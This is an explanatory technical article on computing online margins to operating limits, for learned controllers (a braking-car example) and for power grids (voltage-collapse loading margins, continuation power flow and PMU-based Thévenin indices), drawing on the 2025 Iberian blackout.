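# Online measures of distance to operating limits for learned controllers

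## What a margin measures, and for which controller

Power grids, aircraft, chemical plants and cars all use automatic controllers. A controller reads measurements such as voltage, speed or distance, and many times a second it sends commands to generators, valves or brakes. The plant is the equipment that receives these commands, together with its physical surroundings. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the rule that turns measurements into commands. In a learned controller, also called a policy, the rule comes from data or from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. The rule is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) list poor interpretability,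 poor performance in unfamiliar conditions and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the weaknesses of such policies. Retraining adds another difficulty, because the policy may then send different commands for the same measurements even though the plant has not changed.

An operating limit is a bound on a physical quantity, or the edge of stability, that the system must not cross. The term has an official meaning in power engineering. NERC (2018), which writes reliability standards for North American grids, proposed a definition that covers equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits. Operators apply these limits to the state of the grid both before and after a contingency, typically the sudden loss of a line or generator. ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023) gives 1 April 2024 as the date the revised definition took effect.

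A margin is the remaining distance to an operating limit, in stated units and under a stated assumption about future control and disturbances. It is online if a computer calculates it from current data while the system runs, early enough for an operator or backup controller to act on it.

### Unusual data and remaining room

A system can look normal with little room left. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* retraces the last half hour from the final report of the European grid operators' expert panel. Two episodes of oscillation passed through the system, at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also pushed voltages up. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kV on the 400 kV network. Some 80 seconds later the two countries were losing synchronism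 with the rest of Europe. Voltages had climbed, plants had disconnected, and each disconnection removed some of the reactive power absorption that had been holding voltage down. (Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that moves voltage up or down without delivering net energy.)

Anyone watching for oscillations on the day of the 2025 Iberian blackout had two alarms and then an all-clear. But operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system required and the amount generators supplied, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). At critical moments, several conventional generators delivered less than 75% of what the system operator had asked of them.

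Most monitors for learned components look for unusual data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into those that check whether operating conditions are as expected, those that reject inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for anomalies in the network's internal states or outputs. Its test case is runway detection during landing. None of these monitors measures the distance to a limit. An operator has to treat unusual data as a sign of trouble, which can lead to both false alarms and missed problems.

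Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, showed that a system can stay well within its limits even when its data look unlike the training data. They used the cartpole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, and then changed the gravity, the pole's length and the pole's mass. For each setting they ran 100 simulations of up to 20 time steps and computed an anomaly score and a robustness degree. The anomaly score was the likelihood of the trajectory, judged against trajectories from the training environment. The robustness degree was the smallest distance during the run to either of two limits, a pole angle of 12 degrees and a cart position 2.4 units from the centre. For many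 settings the likelihood dropped sharply, but the pole stayed up and the robustness degree remained high.

The network did tend to do worse under stronger gravity and for a certain range of pole lengths, so unfamiliar conditions were sometimes a fair warning. Lin and colleagues also scored true safety by a reward built on the same two bounds as the robustness degree, so those two measures were likely to agree. The more important finding is that the likelihood tracked both of them poorly.

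Anomaly detection is still useful alongside margins. A margin computed from a model of the plant is wrong when the model is wrong, and unusual data are often the first sign of that. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) therefore treats the two as separate tools, with reachability analysis used to tell whether the system is close to an unsafe set of states, and uncertainty estimates or out-of-distribution detectors used to find situations where the network's output is unreliable.

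### A braking car

The opposite failure, ordinary data with little room left, needs only a car and a brake. A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead and must stay at least 5 m away from it. Its distance to the limit is now 55 m. Suppose that the brakes act at once and with constant force. A car at speed *v* that decelerates at *a* needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, so with a gap *d* to the obstacle its closest approach leaves a margin of

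$$m(a) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} - 5 .$$

The car is 55 m from the limit. The best braking that the tyres and road allow is 8 m/s², which would stop the car in 25 m and leave a margin of 30 m. The policy in charge brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop and leaves a margin of 5 m. The present distance (55 m), the best-control margin (30 m) and the policy margin (5 m) are all defensible figures for the same car and limit at the same instant.

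If developers retrain the policy, perhaps for passenger comfort, and the new version brakes at 3.7 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 54 m and the policy margin shrinks to just under 1 m. The present distance is still 55 m and the best-control margin is still 30 m, because neither depends on the policy's braking. An anomaly detector would also have little evidence of the change, since speed and gap are the same as before and 3.7 m/s² is an unremarkable deceleration for a car.

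The general definitions follow the same pattern. Let ℓ(*x*) be the signed distance from state *x* to the set of forbidden states, positive while there is room. The policy margin is the smallest value that ℓ takes along the future trajectory if policy π stays in charge, and the best-control margin is the largest such minimum that any admissible control could achieve:

$$M_\pi(x) = \min_{t \ge 0} \ell\big(x^{\pi}(t)\big), \qquad M^{*}(x) = \sup_{u}\, \min_{t \ge 0} \ell\big(x^{u}(t)\big).$$

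Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call the best-control quantity the safety value function. So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, define the policy quantity with the sign reversed, as the worst constraint value that the system will meet under a given policy, and point out that the optimal policy can do no worse. Since the minimum over time includes the present moment, the three numbers always stand in one order:

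$$M_\pi(x) \le M^{*}(x) \le \ell(x).$$

Both larger numbers therefore overstate the margin of the policy in control, and the size of the error can't be determined from those numbers alone. In the example, the best-control margin overstates the policy's margin by 25 m before retraining and 29 m after.

The best-control margin shows whether a rescue is still possible. If the car continues at 20 m/s, it uses up its 30 m margin in 1.5 s, and after that even full braking breaks the limit. A negative policy margin and a positive best-control margin together justify handing control to a backup.

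A measure that ignores the policy still eventually reflects a worse policy, because the policy affects which states the system reaches. The table shows this for both versions of the policy as the car brakes. Each cell gives the value in metres, first under the old policy (4 m/s²) and then under the retrained one (3.7 m/s²).

| Time since braking began | Present distance | Best-control margin | Policy margin |
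|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 55.0 / 55.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 5.0 / 0.9 |
| 1 s | 37.0 / 36.9 | 21.0 / 20.2 | 5.0 / 0.9 |
| 3 s | 13.0 / 11.7 | 9.0 / 6.7 | 5.0 / 0.9 |
| Standstill | 5.0 / 0.9 | 5.0 / 0.9 | 5.0 / 0.9 |

The policy margin includes the full 4 m loss from the start. After one second, the best-control margin differs between the two policies by less than 1 m, and the present distance differs by about 15 cm, which ordinary sensor noise could hide. All three measures agree once the car has stopped, but by then it is too late to use the information for that stop.

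Simple hand-written rules produce the same gap between what equipment can do and what its controller will do. In Spain, many renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, a rule that ties reactive power to output. According to POWER, when about 500 MW of their output was lost in the last minute and a half before the blackout, they absorbed proportionally less reactive power and voltage rose further. A margin estimate that assumed these plants would absorb as much reactive power as their hardware allowed would have been too high under that rule. The expert panel now recommends replacing such schemes with active voltage control.

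### Four questions to ask of any margin

The figures of 55, 30 and 5 m differ only in what they assume, so a margin is almost meaningless without its assumptions. To interpret one, a reader needs to know which limit it is measured to, its units, what future control and disturbance it assumes, and what it is computed from (measurements only, a model of the plant, queries to the policy, or the policy's weights).

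A system with ample room to one limit may have almost none to another. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), an electricity transmission system whose voltages and flows are within limits is still in the "alert state" if its reserve capacity has fallen by more than 20% for over 30 minutes and the operator cannot make up the loss. But the regulation counts only reserves of active power, which balance supply with demand and hold frequency, as "reserve capacity". It defines reactive power reserve, which maintains voltage, separately. An operator can therefore pass the reserve test and still be short of the means to control voltage.

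Units affect how large a margin looks. The car's 5 m margin is equivalent to a quarter of a second of extra reaction time at 20 m/s, or a braking shortfall of 0.36 m/s², since the policy margin reaches zero when braking falls to 3.64 m/s². Five metres sounds more comfortable to a driver than a 9% loss of braking. In the cartpole study, the robustness degree is the smaller of an angle in degrees and a position in units of length, so its unit depends on which limit is nearer.

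*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) moves further from physical distance. It defines a learned agent's safety margin as the number of consecutive random actions the agent can take while its expected loss of reward stays, with high confidence, within a chosen tolerance. Measuring that loss directly requires repeated simulation of the future, which is usually too slow for online use, so Grushin and colleagues calibrated a fast proxy, computed from the policy's own outputs, against simulations done beforehand. For an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of its losses fell within the lowest 5% of margins. The margin is useful for deciding when a human should look, but it cannot stand in for a distance to an operating limit because it measures closeness to a drop in score and assumes that the agent returns to its policy after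 a burst of random actions. The calibration also applies only to the trained agent it was made for.

A margin depends most on what is assumed about future control. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues put a safety monitor around several learned controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car. At each control step, the monitor takes the steering command the controller has just issued, holds it constant over a short horizon, and computes a set of boxes guaranteed to contain every position the car could reach under that command. If a box touches a wall or a cone, a backup controller takes over. The method never analyses the network, which is an advantage because such analysis rarely scales to networks of realistic size. But the boxes don't account for any change the controller makes to the steering command within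 the horizon.

Suppose retraining had left the braking car with a policy that decelerates at only 2 m/s², too weakly to stop in time. Its policy margin is negative from the start. A check that looks two seconds ahead with the command held constant raises no alarm at first, because the car is still 3.3 s from the limit. The alarm comes 1.3 s into the braking, when the best-control margin has shrunk from 30 m to about 12 m. That is still enough here for a backup to stop the car in time, though a longer delay or a weaker backup would use it up.

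Disturbances also affect the margin. On a wet road that caps deceleration at 3.5 m/s², the best-control margin drops from 30 m to minus 2 m, and the policy margin falls too. Wang and colleagues describe robust versions of the value function that assume the worst disturbance within a stated bound. The resulting margin is smaller, and it holds only while the actual disturbance stays within that bound.

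Whether a measure stays accurate after a policy is retrained depends on its inputs. Lin and colleagues' monitor needs only the system's recorded states. A trained predictor uses them to forecast the next few steps, and the monitor computes the robustness degree from the forecast. But the predictor has learned the old policy's behavior, so after the policy is retrained, it would keep forecasting a stop at 4 m/s² until its errors accumulated. This is one reason Lin and colleagues continually correct their error bounds and add new predictors when forecasts go wrong.

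With a plant model and permission to query the policy, a computer can simulate the installed policy. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) uses simulation to approximate the worst future constraint value numerically at run time, over a finite horizon. However, it simulates a "design policy" rather than the nominal policy that proposes the commands, so the resulting margin belongs to the design policy. Methods that work from the weights can cover every state in a region at once, but they must start over whenever the weights change. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), which checks such guarantees during operation, still allows updates to the policy and its safety certificate only between episodes.

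Three kinds of measures quantify how far a running system is from its operating limits. Voltage-stability and loadability indices estimate how much more power a grid can deliver before voltage collapse. They use readings from phasor measurement units, which record time-synchronised voltages and currents across the grid. Robustness degrees come from signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about signals over time. Each is a signed number for how far a trajectory satisfies or breaks a rule such as "voltage recovers within two seconds". Reachability analysis derives margins from the states the system can reach, using either a reachable set under a particular controller or a value function under the best control available.

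## The distance to voltage collapse in a power grid

As transmission lines carry more power, short lines reach a heat limit first, medium-length lines a voltage-drop limit and long lines a stability limit, as Reinhard, Sauer and Domínguez-García explain in *On Computing Power System Steady-State Stability Using Synchrophasor Data*. Operators can work out how close a line is to the heat and voltage-drop limits from ordinary current and voltage measurements, but the distance to the stability limit is harder to measure.

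A line can deliver only a limited amount of power because each extra ampere a load draws increases the voltage drop along the line. The load receives power in proportion to voltage times current. Drawing more current therefore increases the power at light load, but past a certain point the lost voltage outweighs the extra current and the power falls. If equipment keeps increasing its current after that, it lowers the voltage further and can cause voltage collapse, in which voltages fall steadily until there is a blackout.

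### One source, one line, one load

The smallest model with this behaviour has two buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. At one bus a source holds the voltage at *E*. A line with reactance *X*, its opposition to alternating current, runs to the other bus, where a load draws active power *P* and reactive power *Q* at voltage *V*. If the load voltage lags the source by an angle δ, the power that arrives is

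$$P = \frac{EV}{X}\sin\delta, \qquad Q = \frac{EV\cos\delta - V^2}{X}.$$

Multiplying both equations by *X*, moving *V*² to the left of the second, then squaring and adding them removes the angle:

$$(XP)^2 + (XQ + V^2)^2 = E^2V^2 .$$

This is a quadratic equation in *V*², and its solutions are

$$V^2 = \frac{E^2}{2} - XQ \pm \sqrt{\frac{E^4}{4} - XE^2Q - X^2P^2}.$$

The same load can therefore have two possible voltages. As the load grows, the expression under the root shrinks. When it reaches zero, the two solutions merge, and any larger load has no solution.

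Engineers usually give these quantities in per unit, as fractions of a chosen base value. With *E* = 1, *X* = 0.5 and a load that draws no reactive power, the solutions become *V*² = (1 ± √(1 − *P*²))/2, and the largest possible *P* is 1.0.

| Load *P* | Upper voltage | Lower voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.259 |
| 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 0.95 | 0.810 | 0.586 |
| 0.99 | 0.755 | 0.655 |
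| 1.00 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

These points, plotted with power on the horizontal axis, form the power-voltage curve, or nose curve, and the last row is its tip. Grids normally operate on the upper part of the curve. Mansour and Cañizares point out in *Voltage Stability* that on the lower part, voltage falls as demand falls, and the system is unstable.

At *P* = 0.8 the voltage is 0.894 and the loading margin, the extra power the line could deliver, is 0.2. The voltage alone is a poor measure of this margin because it falls by only 0.106 over the first 0.8 of load, then by 0.187 over the remaining 0.2, with about a quarter of that last drop in the final 0.01. At the tip the load's impedance equals the line's, and several indices computed from phasor measurements are based on this equality.

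The maximum in this example is *E*²/2*X*. Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Power Flow Solvability with Volt-Var Controlled Inverter-Based Resources*, give the version for a line that also has resistance *R*:

$$P_{\max} = \frac{E^2}{2X^2}\left(-R + \sqrt{R^2 + X^2}\right).$$

A resistance of 0.1 lowers the maximum deliverable power from 1.0 to 0.82. At *P* = 0.8, a model that omits this resistance would overstate the margin tenfold, giving 0.2 instead of 0.02.

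### From one line to a whole grid

A grid has many loads, so its margin has a meaning only once someone has specified which loads grow and which generators supply the increase. Huang and Weng (2026), in *Loadability Assessment for Large-Load Integration*, write this as

$$P(x) = P^0 + \lambda\,\Delta P, \qquad Q(x) = Q^0 + \lambda\,\Delta Q,$$

where *x* contains the unknown voltages and angles, *P*⁰ and *Q*⁰ are the present injections at each bus, and Δ*P* and Δ*Q* describe the pattern of change. The number λ says how far the grid has moved along that pattern. Loadability is the largest load the grid can supply along it, and the loading margin is what remains between the present load and that maximum, usually in megawatts.

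Greene and Dobson (1998), in *Voltage Collapse Margin Sensitivity Methods applied to the Power System*, calculated the margin to voltage collapse for a 40-bus model of south-west England. From a base load of 3,575 MW, they raised demand at nine buses in fixed proportions until the model collapsed at 5,380 MW, a margin of 1,805 MW. At collapse, the voltage at the Indian Queens bus had fallen from 0.90 to 0.57 per unit.

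That margin depends heavily on where the load grows, so a forecast with the right total demand could still give a badly wrong margin. By a calculation from Greene and Dobson's sensitivity formula and published values, an extra megawatt of load at Indian Queens, with its usual share of reactive power, uses up about 2.9 MW of margin. An extra megawatt at the bus that takes the largest share of the assumed growth uses up only about 0.3 MW.

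The margin also depends on which generators supply the added load. In the south-west England model, a single bus supplied all the additional active power, and its output rose from 819 to 2,749 MW to cover both the new load and the extra losses. Sharing the increase among several plants would change the flows on the lines and therefore the margin.

The margin also assumes that no further line fails. Greene and Dobson removed each line in turn and recalculated the margin. Losing the only connection to a generator producing 1,099 MW reduced it the most, to 1,367 MW. The worst outage that left every bus connected reduced it to 1,464 MW. An operator who must be able to survive any one of these outages therefore has a usable margin of at most 1,367 MW.

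An outage can also remove the present operating point immediately. Mansour and Cañizares give a two-bus example with *X* = 0.5 and a load whose reactive power is a quarter of its active power. From the equations above, the maximum load is 0.78. If an outage raises *X* to 0.6, the maximum drops to 0.65, so a load of 0.7 that was stable before the outage has no solution after it.

All of these margins assume some rule for the equipment that controls voltage. Greene and Dobson held transformer settings and switched compensation devices fixed, and they modelled generators as holding their voltage until they ran out of reactive power. Their margin applies only under those rules, just as the braking car's policy margin applies only to one way of braking. Mansour and Cañizares also describe an optimisation that can choose generator voltages and active outputs to maximise the margin, which gives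 the grid's closest counterpart to a best-control margin. A learned controller that holds voltage steady also makes voltage an even poorer indicator of the distance to collapse.

The loading margin measures how much more load a grid can supply, so it also does not capture the danger of rising voltages. Voltages were rising before the 2025 Iberian blackout.

### Tracing the curve to its tip

No simple formula gives the tip for a large grid, so engineers trace the curve numerically. An ordinary power flow program takes the loads as given and solves for the voltages, usually by Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the equations until the error is small. Each step uses the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how power at every bus responds to small changes in voltage and angle. At the tip the Jacobian becomes singular, meaning it has no inverse, and *PFΔ* (2025), a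 benchmark dataset for power flow, describes Newton's method as prone to diverge there. A failed run near the tip therefore does not prove that the grid has no solution.

Continuation power flow avoids this problem by following the curve from a known point. The two-bus example shows the steps, starting at *P* = 0.8 and *V* = 0.894.

1. **Predict.** The slope of the curve here is −0.373, so raising the load by 0.1 should lower the voltage by 0.037. The prediction is *V* = 0.857 at *P* = 0.9.
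2. **Correct.** Newton's method starts from the prediction and solves the actual equations at *P* = 0.9, which gives *V* = 0.847. The program then repeats both steps from this new point.
3. **Pass the tip.** The slope is now −0.609. A larger step of 0.2 predicts *V* = 0.725 at *P* = 1.1, where no solution exists, so the correction fails. If the program instead fixes the voltage at 0.725 and solves for the load, it finds *P* = 0.999. Lowering the voltage to 0.65 gives *P* = 0.988. The load has begun to fall, so the curve has passed its tip.

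Programs differ in how they handle the last stage. Mansour and Cañizares describe halving the step whenever the correction might fail, so the program approaches the tip of the curve but does not pass it. Huang and Weng treat λ as another unknown and measure each step along the curve. The correction can then change voltage and load together, and the larger set of equations can remain solvable where the ordinary Jacobian is singular.

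The calculation requires a full network model, with the impedance of every line, the present connections and the limits of the generators. It also needs a state estimate, the set of voltages and angles across the grid that best fits the available measurements. If the model includes a line that is out of service, the program will trace the curve correctly, but for a grid that differs from the real one.

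### When a generator reaches its reactive limit

The worked example assumes that the source has unlimited reactive power. A real generator's supply is limited, and once it runs out, the operating point can disappear before the tip of the curve.

The line consumes reactive power equal to *X* times the square of the current. With no reactive load, the generator has to supply only that amount, which is 0.4 per unit at *P* = 0.8 and 1.0 at the tip. Suppose the generator can supply at most 0.5. It reaches this limit when the current is 1.0, where the load and its voltage are both 0.866. The current cannot rise further because the reactive supply is fixed, so the equations allow more power only at a higher voltage. Greene and Dobson describe the same effect in larger systems, where the operating point suddenly lies on the lower, unstable half of a new curve. The loading margin at *P* = 0.8 is 0.066,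 a third of the 0.2 calculated without the limit.

Mansour and Cañizares call this a limit-induced bifurcation, and they call the merging of solutions at the tip of a smooth curve a saddle-node bifurcation. The Jacobian becomes singular at a saddle-node bifurcation but not at a limit-induced one. In the example, the curve is still fairly shallow at 0.866, with a slope of −0.5. A monitor that checks for a singular Jacobian or a steep voltage drop could therefore miss the approaching limit. Dobson and Lu (1992), in *Voltage collapse precipitated by the immediate change in stability*, warned that calculations of load power margin can mislead for this reason.

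The size of the error varies from grid to grid. In the south-west England model, Greene and Dobson lowered one generator's reactive limit from 660 to 630 MVAr (the unit of reactive power). The system then became unstable at 5,379 MW, when that generator reached its limit, while the saddle-node of the new curve lay at 5,385 MW. Across all the line outages they tested, the two kinds of collapse point were never more than 11 MW apart. However, their saddle-node calculations still included each generator limit as the load grew. Leaving out limits altogether is a different mistake, and it triples the margin in the two-bus example. *An extensive study on the influence of operational limits*, by Neves and Alberto, examines how reactive limits affect both the distance to collapse and the type of collapse in a three-bus system.

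Neither type of collapse point accounts for time. The curve describes a grid whose loads and slow controls have settled, which may take minutes after an outage. Mansour and Cañizares simulated a load centre that received the same reactive support early in one run and late in another. The voltage recovered in the first run but collapsed in the second, even though the network could have sustained a steady operating point. A positive loading margin means that such a point exists, but the grid may still fail to reach it after a disturbance.

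### Faster estimates and the control room

Recent work tries to avoid some or all of the tracing. In *Evaluating Power Flow Manifold from Local Data around a Single Operating Point*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the boundary without a network model. They first estimate the Jacobian from small fluctuations around the present state. Because of the special structure of the power flow equations, the Jacobian and the present powers and voltages determine all the higher derivatives. Zheng and colleagues use these derivatives to write a path across the surface of possible operating points as a ratio of two polynomials. The path reaches the estimated boundary where the denominator becomes zero.

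Zheng and colleagues needed 5 simulated data points for a 4-bus system and 14 for a 9-bus system. With the smallest fluctuations, the average voltage error in the 9-bus system rose from 0.0008 per unit at 80% of the distance to the boundary to 0.029 at 99%, where an operator would most need accuracy. The estimated boundary can lie on either side of the true one, depending on how many terms the polynomials have. Zheng and colleagues leave large grids and systems with saturation for future work, so the method does not yet handle reactive limits like the one that cut the two-bus margin to a third.

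Khan and Nazaripouya instead test whether a solution exists, without computing it. They consider inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, whose reactive output follows a fixed function of local voltage. Given one known solution, another set of power injections is guaranteed to have a solution if it meets their condition. The condition accounts for the inverters' control rule, which most margin calculations include only crudely. However, a grid that fails the test may still have a solution.

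Huang and Weng keep the full model and reduce computation by reusing pieces of curves from earlier calculations. Their program fits an old piece to the present starting point and direction, then corrects the prediction with the present equations. On modified 14- and 118-bus test systems, it found the loading limit 4.88 to 21.62 times faster than a standard continuation method with adaptive steps. Those figures exclude the time spent training the program and building its database. The method does not yet continue the curve across reactive limits.

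Speed ratios on test systems do not translate directly into seconds in a control room. *Online monitoring of voltage stability margin using PMU measurements* (Sahu and Verma, 2020) treated continuation power flow as an accurate offline method for checking faster estimates. *Online Dynamic Security Assessment* (Tran, Nguyen and Vu, 2026) describes a broader, "near-real-time" stability assessment for a national control room, which simulates faults and outages on a full grid model fed by the state estimator. The workload grows with the number of failures to check, and even the 40-bus model of south-west England had 52 line outages, each with its own curve.

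A margin also can't be more recent than the state estimate used to calculate it. According to Reinhard and colleagues, operators around 2013 estimated the grid's state several times an hour, so a margin could be several minutes out of date before the calculation began.

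## Estimating the distance to voltage collapse from phasor measurements

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) let a computer estimate the margin to voltage collapse without tracing a curve. The usual method fits a two-bus model to the voltage and current measured at one bus, then calculates how close the load is to that model's maximum power. Some versions need no network model and so avoid its errors, but they depend heavily on how well two buses can represent a whole grid.

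### What a PMU reports

A phasor describes an alternating voltage or current, which is close to a sine wave, by its magnitude and angle. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) calculates phasors from rapid samples of the waveform and stamps each one with the time from a shared clock, usually GPS, so that operators can compare angles at distant substations. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, reports in *Instability Detection Technologies in Power Electronics Dominated Systems* (2026) that typical devices on a 50 Hz grid take 3,200 to 16,000 samples a second and report a result every 5 to 100 ms. Remote terminal units also send measurements to control rooms, but only every 1 to 10 s and without synchronising them.

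A phasor is an estimate, averaged over a short window of samples. According to ENTSO-E, the choice of window length involves a trade-off between limiting sensitivity to noise and following a changing signal faithfully. A phasor also describes a waveform poorly once it stops being a sine wave, as happens during fast transients. When slowly growing load drives the collapse, there is time for many phasor reports, so the reporting rate is rarely the obstacle, and inferring a margin from the phasors is the harder problem.

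### When load and source impedance match

Seen from one bus, a grid that behaves linearly is equivalent to a single voltage source *E* behind a single impedance *Z*<sub>th</sub>, its Thévenin equivalent. (Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current, including the phase shift between them, and combines resistance with reactance.) The load has an impedance too, *Z*<sub>L</sub> = *V*/*I*. If φ is the angle of the load impedance and θ the angle of the source impedance, the load receives the power

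$$P = \frac{E^2\cos\varphi}{|Z_L| + |Z_{th}|^2/|Z_L| + 2|Z_{th}|\cos(\theta-\varphi)} .$$

As customers switch on more equipment, |*Z*<sub>L</sub>| falls. If the load keeps the same ratio of reactive to active power, φ stays fixed and only the first two terms of the denominator change. Their sum is smallest when |*Z*<sub>L</sub>| = |*Z*<sub>th</sub>|, so the power is greatest there. The impedance ratio *k* = |*Z*<sub>th</sub>|/|*Z*<sub>L</sub>| therefore rises from 0 with no load to 1 at the limit.

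The ratio is not a percentage of the margin. In the two-bus example, a load of 0.8 draws a current of 0.894 at a voltage of 0.894, so its impedance is 1.0. The line's impedance is 0.5, which gives *k* = 0.5 when 80% of the maximum power is already in use. With *c* = cos(θ − φ), the correct conversion is

$$\frac{P}{P_{\max}} = \frac{2k(1+c)}{1+k^2+2kc} .$$

For this line and load, *c* is zero. Rizvi, Kundu and Srivastava (2020) report in *Hybrid Voltage Stability and Security Assessment using Synchrophasors* that most Thévenin-based methods raise an alarm at a ratio between 0.7 and 0.9. On the two-bus line, a ratio of 0.7 corresponds to 94% of the maximum power and 0.9 to more than 99%, so an alarm set at 0.9 would leave a margin of about half a percent of the maximum power.

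The conversion also assumes a particular pattern of load growth. Lentz and Alberto, in *Avaliação de Índices de Estabilidade de Tensão*, argue that such indices must work for every type of load increase if operators are to apply them correctly. If the reactive share rises as the load grows, φ changes and equal impedances no longer mark the exact maximum of active power.

### Estimating the source from successive samples

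A PMU at the load bus measures *V* and *I*, which give the load impedance at once. It cannot measure *E* or *Z*<sub>th</sub>. They are linked by

$$E = V + Z_{th}I ,$$

which contains four unknown numbers, since *E* and *Z*<sub>th</sub> each have a real and an imaginary part. One sample supplies two equations, so the calculation needs at least two samples taken at different loads. Subtracting one from the other removes *E* and leaves *Z*<sub>th</sub> = −Δ*V*/Δ*I*.

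Suppose the load impedance in the two-bus example falls from 1.0 to 0.95. With the source's angle as zero, the phasors are:

| Load impedance | Voltage *V* | Current *I* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.8000 − 0.4000j | 0.8000 − 0.4000j |
| 0.95 | 0.7831 − 0.4121j | 0.8243 − 0.4338j |

Without using a network model, the computer divides the change in voltage by the change in current and reverses the sign. The result is 0.5j, which is exactly the line's reactance.

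Real measurements contain noise, so most methods use many samples and look for the *E* and *Z*<sub>th</sub> that minimise the sum of |*V*<sub>i</sub> + *Z*<sub>th</sub>*I*<sub>i</sub> − *E*|². This least-squares fit has the solution

$$\hat Z_{th} = -\,\frac{\sum_i (V_i-\bar V)(I_i-\bar I)^*}{\sum_i |I_i-\bar I|^2},$$

where bars denote averages over the window and the asterisk reverses the sign of the imaginary part. The denominator measures how much the current varied. If the load barely changes, the denominator is close to zero and small errors have a large effect. In the two-bus example, a 0.2% change in load impedance moves the voltage phasor by only 0.0008, so an error of less than a tenth of a percent in the voltage is as large as the signal.

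Noise in the current also biases the result, because random current errors add to the denominator but average out of the numerator. This makes the estimated source impedance too small and the margin too large. *Total* least squares allows for errors in both voltage and current. *A Survey of Voltage Stability Indicators Based on Local Synchronized Phasor Measurements* (Hagmar, Le and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was less sensitive to noise than the methods its developers compared it with.

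Corsi and Taranto's adaptive method avoids long windows by neglecting the source's resistance and starting from a guess for *E*. For a load that draws no reactive power, each sample then gives a reactance directly:

$$X = \frac{\sqrt{E^2-|V|^2}}{|I|} .$$

If the guess is right, the computed reactance stays the same when the load changes. With a guess of 1.05 instead of 1.0, the two samples in the table give reactances of 0.615 and 0.607. With a guess of 0.95, they give 0.358 and 0.371. The direction of the drift shows whether the guess is too high or too low, and the program corrects the guess a little at each sample. Larger corrections reach the answer sooner but can make the estimate oscillate, so Hagmar and colleagues recommend balancing speed against stability.

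### The window dilemma

All of these calculations assume that the rest of the grid stays the same while the load changes. The measurement window must therefore be long enough for the load to vary but short enough for the rest of the grid not to, and such a window does not always exist. Hagmar and colleagues conclude that this can significantly reduce the speed or accuracy of Thévenin indices.

The two-bus example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the load impedance falls from 1.0 to 0.95 as before, but the source voltage also changes by 1% between the samples. The true impedance ratio at the second sample is 0.53. The two-sample estimate is 0.82 if the source voltage fell, which is high enough to trigger many alarms, and 0.39 if it rose, which makes the line look safer than it is.

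A change in the source alone causes a worse error. Because the load impedance stays constant, voltage and current rise or fall together, and −Δ*V*/Δ*I* equals −*Z*<sub>L</sub>. The ratio of magnitudes is then exactly 1, the value that indicates collapse, whatever the real margin. A negative resistance in the estimate reveals the error, but a monitor that keeps only the magnitudes loses this information. A voltage controller acting elsewhere in the grid within the window can produce a similar error.

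One partial remedy uses only magnitudes and powers. Taking the squared magnitude of both sides of *E* = *V* + *Z*<sub>th</sub>*I* gives

$$|E|^2 = |V|^2 + |I|^2|Z_{th}|^2 + 2PR + 2QX .$$

Three samples are enough to eliminate |*E*|² and |*Z*<sub>th</sub>|², which leaves one linear equation in the source's resistance *R* and reactance *X*. More samples supply the second equation and some redundancy. Since the source's angle doesn't appear in these equations, drift in that angle doesn't affect the estimate, but a change in the source's voltage magnitude does.

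*Voltage Stability Assessment Using Synchronized Phasor Measurements* (2018) computes the source impedance from measurements made at a single instant along a transmission corridor, instead of from samples taken over time. It tests this method on a modified model of the Argentine grid in which the loss of a large power station causes slow voltage instability around Buenos Aires.

Rizvi and colleagues calculate the second sample. They start from the state estimate, apply a small assumed load increase through the network's Jacobian, and use the predicted voltage and current in place of a later measurement. This avoids waiting for the load to change, but it again requires a network model and makes the speed of the index depend on the state estimator. Matavalam, Rizvi and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Comparative Analysis of Measurement Based Centralized Online Voltage Stability Indices*, note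 that control centres can adopt such methods easily because the methods typically reuse the state estimator's output.

### Indices from one snapshot

The L-index, which Kessel and Glavitsch proposed in 1986, also needs only one snapshot. It compares each load bus's voltage with the voltage it would have if no load drew current and every generator held its present voltage. Engineers sort the network's admittance matrix, which relates the currents at all buses to their voltages, into blocks for load buses (*L*) and generator buses (*G*). The no-load voltages and the index are then

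$$V_0 = -\,Y_{LL}^{-1}Y_{LG}V_G, \qquad L_j = \left|1-\frac{V_{0j}}{V_j}\right| .$$

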